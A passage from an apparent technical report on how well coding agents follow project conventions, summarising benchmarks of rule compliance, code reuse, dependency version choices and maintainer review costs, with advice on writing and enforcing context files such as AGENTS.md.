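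3. **Supply the documentation.** Put the relevant pages for the installed version of httpx in the prompt. A clear drop in replacements points to missing or outdated knowledge. If there is no drop, order the agent to use each library and compare the pass rates to check for weak skill.

4. **Force a read of the project.** Paste a file that uses httpx into the prompt, since an instruction to open it may not work. If replacements nearly disappear, and the earlier logs show that the agent usually skipped the file, failure to read was the main cause. If the agent had already been opening the file, the improvement may instead come from seeing httpx twice.

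5. **Change the harness.** Run the same model in another harness with the same files and permissions. If the rate changes a lot, compare the two harnesses' instructions and tools, including the order in which they list options, because models in the *BiasBusters* tests tended to favour services near the top. If the rate stays the same, keep the harness and try models from other developers. A preference that follows each developer's own products suggests an effect of data selection or post-training. Separating those two requires an open model that is available both before and after post-training.

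## Testing whether an agent follows a project's conventions

An agent's change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the maintainer. For example, a project's guide may require an entry in the changelog (the list of changes in each release), which ordinary tests don't check for. Researchers have therefore begun to score agents on whether they follow a project's rules, separately from whether the code works. Agents break many of these rules, though most of the failures don't look like familiarity bias.

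### Turning a written rule into an automatic check

Django, a Python framework for building websites, requires contributors to use `assertIs` when a test checks that a value is exactly `True` or `False`. The more general `assertTrue` also accepts anything that Python treats as true, such as the number 1. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows a repair in which an agent wrote `self.assertTrue(all(...))` instead. The repair passed the full test suite. The two forms would behave the same here because Python's `all` returns only `True` or `False`, so a tester has to check for the rule itself.

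Such a check has two parts. A precondition finds the places where the rule applies, and a post-condition determines whether the agent followed it there. If the precondition finds nothing, the verdict is "not applicable", which counts neither for nor against the agent. A check for Django's rule might work like this:

| What the agent did | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Added `assertIs(is_valid, True)` | Followed |
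| Added `assertTrue(is_valid)` | Broken |
| Added no assertion about a true-or-false value | Not applicable |
| Left a test file that Python cannot read | Undecided |

To build the SWE-CC benchmark, Dang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read the contributor documentation of 12 Python projects and split it into 1,759 individual rules. They kept the 823 that were mandatory, applied to the contributor's own work and left evidence that a program could inspect. Opus 5 then wrote a short program to check each rule and tested it on invented cases that followed the rule, broke it or fell outside it. The programs score only what the agent wrote or changed, so an agent isn't penalized for existing code.

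Only 294 of the 823 checks are exact, such as one that measures the length of the summary line in a commit (a saved set of changes with a message describing it). The other 529 rely on an approximation. For example, Django's convention is to write commit messages in the past tense, so the check looks for a first verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. This check's results matched a reader's judgment on 99.6% of 3,661 commit messages. Two reviewers examined a sample of 150 checks from the full set, and their verdicts suggest that about 87% of all the checks encode their rule correctly. Most of the reviewers' disagreements were about preconditions that applied a rule too broadly.

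A tester should report how many rules applied as well as how many the agent followed, because an agent can raise its score by doing less. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no description is subject to 6 rules and satisfies all of them. A fuller submission with a description and release notes is subject to 24 and satisfies 23. The second has the lower score but is probably more useful to a maintainer.

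### How often agents broke the rules of 12 projects

In a study published in October 2026, Dang and colleagues gave agents 500 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and required them to prepare commits and a pull request as well as the repair. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 in two open-source harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In one condition, the prompt gave the location of the project's rules and told the agent to read them before starting. In the other, the agent had a local file with all the rules already extracted.

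Without that file, the agents solved 75% to 94% of the tasks but broke 43.1% of the applicable rules, excluding those the checks could not decide. With the undecided rules included, about 23 rules applied to a successful run, and the run broke nearly 8 of them, or about a third.

The rate also varies widely with the kind of rule. The table averages the two harnesses, and its last column is an estimate from the published counts and rates.

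| Kind of rule | Followed without the file | Followed with the file | Share of all violations without the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| Pull request and release details | 38% | 55% | 19% |
| Language and framework style | 84% | 86% | 12% |
| Commits | 62% | 89% | 10% |
| Tests | 69% | 73% | 8% |
| Documentation | 62% | 62% | 6% |
| Code quality | 41% | 55% | 6% |
| Specialised changes | 72% | 72% | under 1% |

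Rules on the use of AI, such as a requirement to disclose which tools the contributor used, account for about 39% of the violations. Without these rules, the overall violation rate would fall from 43% to about 33%. An unattended agent cannot honestly satisfy some of them. Eighteen of the 823 checks, most of them about AI, involve a human contributor, such as a statement that a person has read and understood the change. Dang and colleagues count these checks because the projects apply them to everyone, but failing them is weak evidence about an agent's coding habits.

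Agents tried to open the project's rules in only 28.9% of runs, even though the prompt told them to, and the model received at least some of the text in just 12.6% of runs. In the other attempts, the harness cut the output short or the agent mishandled the page. GPT-5.6 Luna tried to open the rules in 75.6% of its OpenHands runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in fewer than 4% of its runs in either harness.

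When the rules were in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs and compliance rose by about 9 percentage points, to 66%. Compliance with commit rules improved most, which suggests that agents had mostly lacked information about them, while compliance with style rules hardly changed. Faulty checks may account for some of the remaining violations, but agents also broke rules in a file they had opened.

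These results come from a narrow set of tasks. All 500 are bug fixes, 231 of them in Django, and 304 of the 823 rules did not apply in any run. An agent that adds features or retires old functions would face a different mix of rules.

### Behavioural and contribution norms

Jinja, a Python library for generating text from templates, requires a changelog entry with every code change. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to one of the library's functions. The model wrote new tests, updated the function's documentation and passed all 171 functional checks. But it didn't edit the changelog, which the task description had not mentioned.

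RepoNormBench, published in October 2026, has 121 feature requests from six Python projects and 160 norms, which are project conventions, some of them unwritten. One task involves tiktoken, OpenAI's library for splitting text into tokens, which has code that repairs certain malformed characters before trying again. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new way to split text that skipped this repair, and its change still passed all 18 functional checks.

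The main measure is the norm compliance rate, the share of applicable norms that a change satisfies, averaged over tasks. If *P*ᵢ is the number of norms that the change for task *i* satisfies and *F*ᵢ the number it breaks, then over *n* tasks

norm compliance rate = (1/*n*) Σ *P*ᵢ / (*P*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ)

The norm compliance rate is the percentage of norms satisfied in each task, averaged across tasks. It excludes norms that don't apply or that the checks can't decide, and tasks with no decided norms. If one change satisfies 3 of 4 norms and another satisfies 1 of 10, the rate is (75% + 10%) / 2 = 42.5%. Pooling the norms would give 4 out of 14, or 29%, so a tester comparing two published rates should check which kind of average each one uses.

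He, Zhang and colleagues report separate rates for behavioural and contribution norms. Behavioural norms cover what the program does and how other code can use it, while contribution norms cover accompanying work such as tests, documentation, changelog entries and style. The team compared agents given only the task and the project with agents also given norms gathered by a system called RepoNorm.

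| Model | Behavioural norms, without RepoNorm | Contribution norms, without RepoNorm | Contribution norms, with RepoNorm | Tasks that passed all tests and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 34% | 49% | 4 without, 10 with |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95% | 32% | 43% | 3 without, 6 with |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 25% | 33% | 1 without, 2 with |

The gap between the two kinds of norm exists partly because an agent that builds a feature correctly will often satisfy the behavioural norms by doing so, but it can build the same feature without writing a changelog entry. The high rates of compliance with behavioural norms therefore aren't evidence that the agents looked for those norms.

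Before any task begins, RepoNorm searches a project's documentation, settings and code for norms, then looks for counterexamples to them. In Jinja, it found several functions that return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list, and first proposed that every function reducing a list to one value does so. But `sum` returns zero for an empty list, so RepoNorm narrowed the norm to functions that pick one item from the list. The agent receives each accepted norm with the files it applies to and the evidence for it.

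The paper reports that RepoNorm raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 percentage points, a relative gain of 32% to 45%. Compliance with behavioural norms did not clearly change. Automatically written project documentation did not consistently improve compliance, so the benefit probably came from stating the norms rather than from giving the agent more to read. An AI reviewer judged 86% of a sample of RepoNorm's entries correct, but the entries fully covered only 35 of the benchmark's 160 norms. The gains might have been larger if RepoNorm had found more of the norms.

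Even with RepoNorm, no model passed all the tests and followed all the norms on more than 10 of the 121 tasks, and the improvements in this measure were not statistically significant. Requiring an agent to follow every norm makes low totals likely. Each task has about eight norms on average, so an agent that followed each one independently 65% of the time would follow all eight only 3% of the time (0.65⁸), before counting any failed tests. A joint pass rate is useful to a maintainer who wants a change that needs no corrections, but it doesn't show whether the agent missed one norm or six.

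### Rules from documentation and rules from past code reviews

Much of what maintainers want is missing from contributor guides but appears in code reviews, where they ask for corrections to proposed changes. Two benchmarks take their rules from these reviews.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns review comments into 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. In one task, the program must reject an unsupported data type, and the reviewer's rule requires the error message to name that type. Every task has separate tests for the repair and the rule. It also has two sample repairs, one that works but breaks the rule and one that passes both sets of tests. These show that the rule is a separate requirement and that an agent can meet it.

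The team tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-4o-mini in September 2026. When the prompt included the rule, 221 of 644 working repairs (34%) still broke it. The published rates imply that about 49% broke it when the prompt left it out. That 49% may include repairs that didn't override any project convention, because the team moved each rule from the project where a reviewer had raised it into a different one, whose own files may not have supported it.

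In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on rules within the projects those rules came from. Their benchmark, SWE-SHIELD, links 1,787 rules from past reviews to 495 issues in six projects. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose changes satisfied every applicable rule for 50.2% of issues in one of the benchmark's two parts. Excluding changes to which no rule applied, the share was about 57%. When the team supplied the rules and told the agents to revise their work, the share of issues with a violation fell from 37% to 31% for Sonnet 4.5 and stayed above 30% for every model.

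Documentation is better evidence than review comments that a project's convention was visible, since an agent can open it. A maintainer's comment from years ago may be just as important to the project, but a careful newcomer might never find it. A tester who takes rules from review comments should record whether each rule was also visible in the code or documentation.

| Benchmark | Source of the rules | How it reaches a verdict | What it leaves out |
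|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CC | Contributor documentation | Programs | Optional and subjective rules |
| RepoNormBench | Documentation, settings, code and tests | Programs | Norms unrelated to its tasks |
| SWE-Gate | Reviews from other projects | Programs | Formatting, naming and documentation |
| SWE-SHIELD | Past reviews in the same project | Vote of three models | Simple style rules |

Automated checks give repeatable results, but they can pass work that defeats a rule's purpose. RepoNormBench's documentation checks detect only whether the agent changed the right document. The checks missed 39 of 341 deliberately planted violations, and in all 39 the new documentation was misleading. SWE-CC leaves out rules that a program can't check at all, such as a request for clear explanations.

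A model can judge those rules, but its verdicts are less reliable. The three-model vote in SWE-SHIELD matched human experts 80.8% of the time. In *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, July 2026), a benchmark of 12 models, GPT-5.2 helped to decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When a different model judged a small sample, the two agreed on only 62.1% of it. Dang and colleagues rejected model judges for SWE-CC because the same run could then receive two different scores. A program is the better choice for any rule it can check, and a tester who needs a model for the rest should report those results separately.

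### How much of this is familiarity bias

An agent that leaves out a changelog entry may never have read the rule, or may have stopped once the tests passed. Familiarity bias is a better explanation when the agent does the job but uses a common pattern in place of the local one. Django's `assertTrue` case and an example in *ContextCov* (2026) involving VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, may be examples of this. VS Code's style guide omits unnecessary brackets around a function's single input, as in `event => ...`, but an agent might write `(event) => ...` because many other projects do.

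By this standard, most of the violations in SWE-CC probably do not come from familiarity bias. About 58% concern the use of AI or the details of pull requests and releases, where agents probably fail most often by leaving out a statement or entry. About 30% concern style, commits or tests, where an agent could more easily replace a local pattern with a common one. This division is rough, because a missing test is also an omission, and an agent can put a pull request title in the wrong format out of habit.

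High compliance doesn't rule out familiarity bias either. Dang and colleagues suggest that agents follow 84% of style rules because models already write conventional code. If most projects' style rules match common practice, an agent can satisfy them without reading them. A tester has to look at rules that contradict the agent's habits to find out whether it defers to the project.

Huang and colleagues come closest to this. For some of their rules, they ran the tasks without the rule on nine models and recorded what most of the models did. They labelled the other rules by judgment. All 12 models in the main test scored lower on rules that opposed the default than on rules overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Rules that opposed a default made up 52% of the verdicts, so the gap between them and all other rules was about 12 points.

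But an agent can follow its default without substituting a more popular pattern. For example, agents may skip changelog entries by default, so a rule that requires one would oppose that default even though nothing replaces the entry. The team's other breakdown also doesn't separate replacements from omissions. Rules that required an action or a minimum accounted for 77.1% of failures, and rules that banned or limited something for 20.8%. "Use `assertIs`" and "add a changelog entry" would both be in the first group because both require an action. The two kinds of rule also had similar failure rates, 24% and 21%, so the difference in totals mostly reflects how many rules of each kind the benchmark contains.

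Zhu, Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment that removed omissions altogether (*Precedent or Intent?*, October 2026). They asked agents to add a function to a small web program. The function could be written correctly in either of two ways. For example, it could return an item's number as `1` or as the text `"1"`. They tested six such pairs of options with Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. With no relevant examples in the project, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing files did the opposite, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs.

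The agents returned to their habits when the project was inconsistent. In five of the pairs, the team put the less common pattern in one, two or all three of the files most closely related to the task and left the agents' default in the rest of the project. Agents used the less common pattern in 16% of runs when it was in one of these files, 44% when it was in two and 96% when it was in all three. The prompt told them to follow existing conventions, which may explain why they did so more often than the agents tested by Mohammadi and colleagues, which matched the existing code in only 33% of decisions.

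In the sixth pair, the minority pattern was the agents' default, which suggests a way to test for familiarity bias. When one of the three files used that pattern, agents chose it in 45% of runs, compared with an average of 16% for unusual patterns. But one of the unusual patterns also reached 45%, so a single reversed pair is weak evidence of this bias. Also, the default was the pattern agents used in an empty project, which isn't necessarily the most common one in public code.

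None of these studies distinguishes between violations where the agent omitted something and those where it replaced a local pattern with a more common one. A tester could do so by reading each violation and recording whether the agent left something out or wrote something else in its place. For each replacement, the tester could then count both patterns in a large sample of public code to see which is more common.

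The next step is to reverse the rule. One copy of the project requires `assertIs` and uses it throughout, while the other requires `assertTrue`. Both copies also require a changelog entry. The percentages below are invented.

| Rule | Broken when the project requires the common pattern | Broken when the project requires the rare pattern | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assertTrue` or `assertIs` | 2% | 20% | Familiarity bias is a likely cause |
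| Present-tense or past-tense commit messages | 12% | 13% | The agent is careless about both |
| Changelog entry, required in both copies | 60% | 60% | Omission, which belongs in a separate count |

As with libraries, the comparison should cover many pairs, and the tester should repeat it with the rule pasted into the prompt to see whether the agent had missed the rule. Some of the projects should also mix files that follow one pattern with files that follow the other, since Zhu and colleagues found almost no sign of the agents' defaults when every file followed the same pattern.

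## Estimating the cost to maintainers

An override often creates work for someone other than the person who ran the agent. A reviewer who notices one has to explain the problem, wait for a new version and read the change again. If nobody notices, the extra work is left to whoever maintains the project later.

A second web library leaves the weather project's maintainers with two tools to learn and keep up to date. If the agent writes its own version of `fetch_page`, anyone fixing the retry logic has to fix it twice, and the fault stays in the copy if they don't know it exists. An outdated version of a library may contain a security flaw that its developers have already fixed in a newer release. Agents rarely add to a project's list of dependencies, so duplicated functions may be the more common problem.

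### Rewriting functions the project already has

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes *RepoReuse*, a September 2026 benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend a project and have chances to reuse its code. The benchmark has 75 chains of tasks based on five established Python libraries, and each chain has five turns. In every turn, the agent starts a new session and writes a file with about three functions, while its files from earlier turns stay in the project. The prompt lists the agent's earlier functions and encourages it to reuse them, but doesn't name the useful functions that were in the library from the start.

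The team ran GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.3 in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 turns. Each turn has a reference solution, and the existing functions it calls are the ones the agent is expected to reuse. The benchmark checks three things about each of them:

- **Reading:** the agent displayed at least one line of the function's code during that turn.
- **Reuse:** the new code calls the function.
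- **Duplication:** the new code doesn't call the function, but calls at least 80% of the functions that it calls, leaving out Python's built-in ones. This check covers only functions that call at least three others.

If `fetch_page` called five other functions, for example, new code that called four of them but not `fetch_page` would count as a duplicate.

| Average of the eight model and harness combinations | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
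|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Chains with duplicated logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

In the last row, a chain counts as duplicated from its first duplicate onwards, so the percentage cannot fall. If 13.8% of the unaffected chains gained a duplicate in every turn, 52% would have one by turn five (1 − 0.862⁵). The rise to 50.8% therefore shows that duplicates accumulate, but not that agents create them more often as a project grows.

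Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed as the duplicates accumulated, so a team that looks only at test results would miss the duplicates. However, the agents passed every test in only 47% of turns on average, ranging from 28% to 72% across the combinations.

For example, in the charting library seaborn, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a function that subtracts each group's average from its values. The next turn required summaries of those adjusted values. The agent read its earlier function in full, then wrote the same logic again in a 262-line file. The reference solution called the function and needed 68 lines. The agent's file passed all ten tests, but a maintainer who later changes how the program treats missing values will have to update both versions.

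RepoReuse has no human comparison, and a sound solution with a different design can score badly for reuse. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people on 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. For each pull request, it took the new function that most resembled an existing one and scored how similar the two were. The average was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. The reported ratio of 1.87 compares similarity scores, not numbers of duplicates, and comes from a single project. In a larger sample of Python pull requests, reviewers' comments were slightly more neutral or positive in tone on agents' work than on people's. The researchers suspect that reviewers overlook duplicates in code that looks plausible, but tone alone can't establish that.

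### Why agents bypass code they have read

Poor search can't explain why agents rewrote their own functions. With every combination of model and harness, agents read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions, yet reuse ranged from 67% to 86%. Search matters more for the library's original functions, which agents were more likely to reuse if they had read them. But between the first and last turns, reading of these original functions fell by more than half, while reuse fell by only about three percentage points. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents learned how to call them from their own earlier files.

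The decline in reading is consistent with the agent saving effort. In an experiment with Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent opened an average of 13.5 files per turn when the prompt listed its earlier functions and 27.7 when it didn't, apparently because it relied on the list instead of exploring. But saving effort is a poor explanation for writing 262 lines when calling an existing function would have been enough.

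The same experiment tested whether more information about earlier work would help:

| What the prompt contained about earlier turns | Own functions reused | Chains with duplicates by turn 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list of functions and what they do | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| The complete code | 29.2% | 94.7% |

The short list more than doubled reuse, while the complete code had no benefit. However, only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may account for some of the difference.

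Familiarity could still play a part, since an agent may find it easier to produce a common sequence of pandas calls than to build on a function that exists in only one project. But Ma and colleagues didn't vary how common the existing code was, so RepoReuse can't confirm this. Agents may also have had good reason to avoid some of their earlier functions, since their work often failed a test. A tester could check by comparing how often agents bypass working functions with how often they bypass faulty ones.

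### Old versions with known flaws

The evidence for familiarity is stronger in the library versions that models choose. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow. The models had to write a version number beside every library they imported. Of the versions they gave for requests, 75% were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 releases. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3.

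For every model, the median version predated the end of its training data by 9 to 31 months. Both ends of that range are uncertain because they rely on cutoff dates that the models themselves supplied. For GPT-5.4, whose developer publishes its cutoff date, the gap was about 16 months. Wang and colleagues think that models favour older releases because mentions of them have had longer to accumulate in documentation and dependency lists. They did not measure how often each version appeared in the training data, but the pattern is consistent with familiarity bias.

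Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers involved at least one library version with a publicly known security flaw. Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions had a flaw rated high or critical. When the models wrote a separate dependency list instead, 22% to 44% of answers involved such a version.

These rates overstate how often models choose a vulnerable version. The researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw. If a model gave no version, they substituted the latest release as of February 2026 and counted any flaws in that release. The most common vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, with 400 cases. Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of nine of the ten models, so most of those cases probably come from the substitution. A flaw may also be in a part of the library that the program never uses.

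Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions made little difference, but supplying a safer version for each library reduced the share of affected answers to between 11% and 28%.

Coding agents often look up the latest release. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two current agents on 60 tasks that each called for a new dependency. Among runs that used the expected dependency, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. Both agents declared outdated versions in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs, where no standard command finds the latest version. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% and 22%. Neither agent declared an outdated version in any Python run, mostly because they used a command that selects the latest release.

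An outdated version isn't necessarily unsafe, and the agents sometimes had a good reason to choose one, such as compatibility with an old version of Java. In one run, though, DeepSeek found the latest release of a database library and still picked an older one "for predictability".

The rate of known flaws appears much lower in pull requests to real projects. Singla and colleagues found that agents adding or updating a dependency chose a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. The agents' choices were also harder to repair. Getting to a safe version required a new major release, which can break existing code, in 36.8% of the agents' cases and 12.9% of the people's. Like the team's count of dependency changes, this comparison is only a rough guide.

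### What maintainers reject and correct

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes the most direct test of whether maintainers accept agents' work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, hired four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. SWE-bench's tests had passed 265 of these patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They were not told who wrote each patch.

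The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that the maintainers would refuse about half of the agents' test-passing patches. They refused some because the patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. They refused others for poor code quality, which includes both wordy code and departures from the project's standards, so we can't tell from the results how many refusals were due to overrides. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, and all five models are now old.

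Maintainers who reject agents' pull requests seldom record a reason that resembles an override. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes 4.4% of rejections to the technical approach or code quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests and found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of them. Another 17% failed automated builds or tests. But counting rejections misses any override that a reviewer corrected before accepting the change. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of accepted pull requests had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer.

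Review comments give a better idea of this work. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to sort about 19,000 comments on agents' pull requests. Of these, 10.3% were about readability and consistency, and 3.3% were about maintaining dependencies, imports and the like. Some of these comments must concern overrides, but others could be about things for which the project had no settled practice.

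Maintainers also have to correct code written by people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change, such as a function the contributor could have used. It found no robust difference between agents and people in the same projects. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Duma et al., 2026), found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. If human-written code took two rounds on average, AI-generated code would take about 2.2.

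### Costs that have other causes

Much of the work that agents create for others has nothing to do with overrides. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 43 tasks from mature company codebases. The original changes had a median of 1,465 lines across 15 files. Even the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully delivered only six of the 43 requests (14%). For the eight main models, unfinished features and parts not connected to the rest of the program accounted for 72% of the lost credit. Finishing that work takes a developer's time, but the agent hasn't replaced anything the company had chosen.

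The study scored adherence to conventions separately, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 58 out of 100. That score could reflect some overrides, but it doesn't measure how long they would take to correct.

Estimates should also separate outdated versions by cause. If an agent picks an old release of a library for an empty project, it has made a poor choice about something the project left open. If it lowers a version that the project already specifies, or ignores a rule that requires current releases, it has overridden a local choice. The upgrade may take just as long in either case, but instructions to respect local choices would prevent only the override.

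*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the only controlled trial of how easily other people can extend AI-assisted code. Some of its 151 participants, 95% of whom were professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Other participants then extended the results without AI. The researchers found no significant overall difference in speed or code quality between those who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended code written without AI.

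The trial took place in late 2024, largely before coding agents, and its participants worked closely with the assistants. It covered only one round of further development, and duplicated code may not cause problems until someone changes one copy and forgets the other. Borg and colleagues list excess code among the risks that still need study.

Bug records don't show that agents' changes are generally buggier either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with the same number by people, using data from Python projects up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely. However, the comparison leaves out the effort reviewers put into corrections, because it covers only changes they had already accepted.

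### A team's own estimate

None of these studies measured the minutes lost to an override, so a team has to collect its own figures. For every hundred agent changes, the cost is

cost = *F* × *r* + *M* × *m*

*F* is the number of overrides reviewers find, and *r* is the average time to find and reverse one. *M* is the number they miss, and *m* is the average time a missed one takes up later.

The team can count overrides by applying the first two parts of the override test to the last hundred agent changes, checking whether a local choice was visible and whether the agent departed from it unasked. Reviewers should record only the extra time an override takes, since they would have read the change anyway. A second person should examine the same changes closely, without seeing the earlier comments, to find overrides that ordinary review missed.

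The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of override | Found | Minutes to find and reverse each | Missed | Expected later minutes for each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style or naming | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Rewritten function | 1 | 40 | 3 | 60 | 220 |
| Second library | 1 | 45 | 0 | – | 45 |
| Version older than the project requires | 1 | 15 | 1 | 90 | 105 |
| All | 8 | – | 6 | – | 392 |

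Style problems make up half of the overrides but only 6% of the estimated time lost by maintainers. Rewritten functions account for more than half of the lost time, mainly because reviewers missed three of them. The estimate includes 60 minutes for each missed function, based on an assumed 25% chance that the copy will eventually cause four hours of work.

The second reviewer will miss some overrides too. Suppose that person found 12 overrides, six of them new and six among the eight that ordinary review had caught. If the two reviews were independent, the estimated total is 8 × 12 / 6 = 16 overrides, so two escaped both. A missed override later takes an average of about 45 minutes, so these two add 90 minutes and bring the total time to 482 minutes, or about eight hours per hundred changes. The true number of overrides may be higher, because both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious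 cases.

The time spent later is the weakest part of the estimate. The total falls to about 290 minutes if the chance that a duplicated function causes trouble is 5% instead of 25%, and rises to about 720 minutes if the chance is 50%. A team can improve its guess at this chance by looking through past bug fixes for cases where someone had to correct the same logic in two places.

The team should also apply the method to a hundred changes written by people, preferably for similar tasks. If those take maintainers 300 minutes, the agent's overrides add about three hours of work per hundred changes rather than eight.

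## Writing local choices down and enforcing them

A maintainer who wants agents to keep using httpx can say so in a context file. Agents usually comply, but the file doesn't force them to. Linters, locked dependency lists and monitoring systems can catch some of the cases where agents use something else, though each misses others.

### How harnesses load context files

A harness finds context files by name and location and copies their text into the prompt. The table compares two products, based on Anthropic's documentation from July 2026 and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* from May 2026.

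| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| File name | CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md |
| Loaded at the start | Every such file in the current folder and the folders above it, plus personal and company-wide files | One file per folder from the project's root to the current folder, plus a personal file |
| Files in lower folders | Loaded when the agent reads a file there | Not loaded |
| Size | No limit, but Anthropic recommends under 200 lines | 32 KiB for all files together |

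Both harnesses join the files in order, from the broadest to the one closest to the current folder. In Codex, later text overrides earlier text, and the AGENTS.md format ranks the user's request above every file. When instructions conflict, the model still sees both and has to apply this order itself, and Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. A user with a firm preference is therefore better off repeating it in the request, since naming the service prevented about two thirds of replacements in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

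Some rules never reach the prompt. Claude Code ignores AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md file imports it or links to it. In Codex, AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder. Codex also adds files from the root downwards and stops at the size limit, so a very long root file can keep more specific rules from loading. A tester should check which files loaded before blaming the model, using the `/memory` command in Claude Code or the session log in Codex.

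### Rewriting a vague rule

Suppose the weather project's context file contains the line "Keep networking code consistent." An agent can't tell from this which library to use. "Use httpx for all web requests" is better, but it doesn't mention the old file that still uses requests, or whether Python's built-in `urllib.request` is acceptable. A complete entry might look like this:

```
Fetching web pages
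- Use: fetch_page in weather/fetch.py, which wraps httpx.
- Where: all code in weather/, including tests.
- Exception: weather/old_station.py still uses requests.
  Don't copy it, and don't convert it unless asked.
- Don't use: requests, aiohttp or urllib.request.
  If httpx can't do the job, ask first.
- Check: ruff check --select TID251 weather/
```

The last line runs Ruff, a linter that looks for problems in Python code without running it. TID251 is Ruff's rule against banned imports, and the maintainer lists the banned libraries and the exempt file in `pyproject.toml`. The agent can use the command to check its work, and the maintainer can run it on every pull request.

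Without the exception, an agent would find code that contradicts the rule and have to guess which to follow. RepoNorm's norms likewise come with the files they apply to. OpenAI's sample file more broadly tells Codex to ask before adding any new production dependency, which covers libraries the maintainer didn't think to ban.

### Whether context files work

The main evaluation is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026). It tested Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. The 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added context files. Each agent attempted the tasks with the developers' file, with a file it had generated itself, and with no file.

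The agents largely followed the instructions. They used uv, a fairly new tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when a context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. A written instruction can get agents to use a tool they would hardly ever choose on their own. The comparison may overstate the effect, because projects that mention uv are more likely to have been set up for it.

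However, the agents did not solve significantly more tasks. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and the generated files lowered it by 2%. The developers' files increased costs by up to 19% and the generated ones by 23% on average. Agents with context files ran more tests and read more of the project, but overviews of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant files sooner.

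*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reported a similar result in July. The experiment tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, for 288 runs in total.

| Project information supplied | Claude Code runs that passed | Codex runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
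| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole context file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
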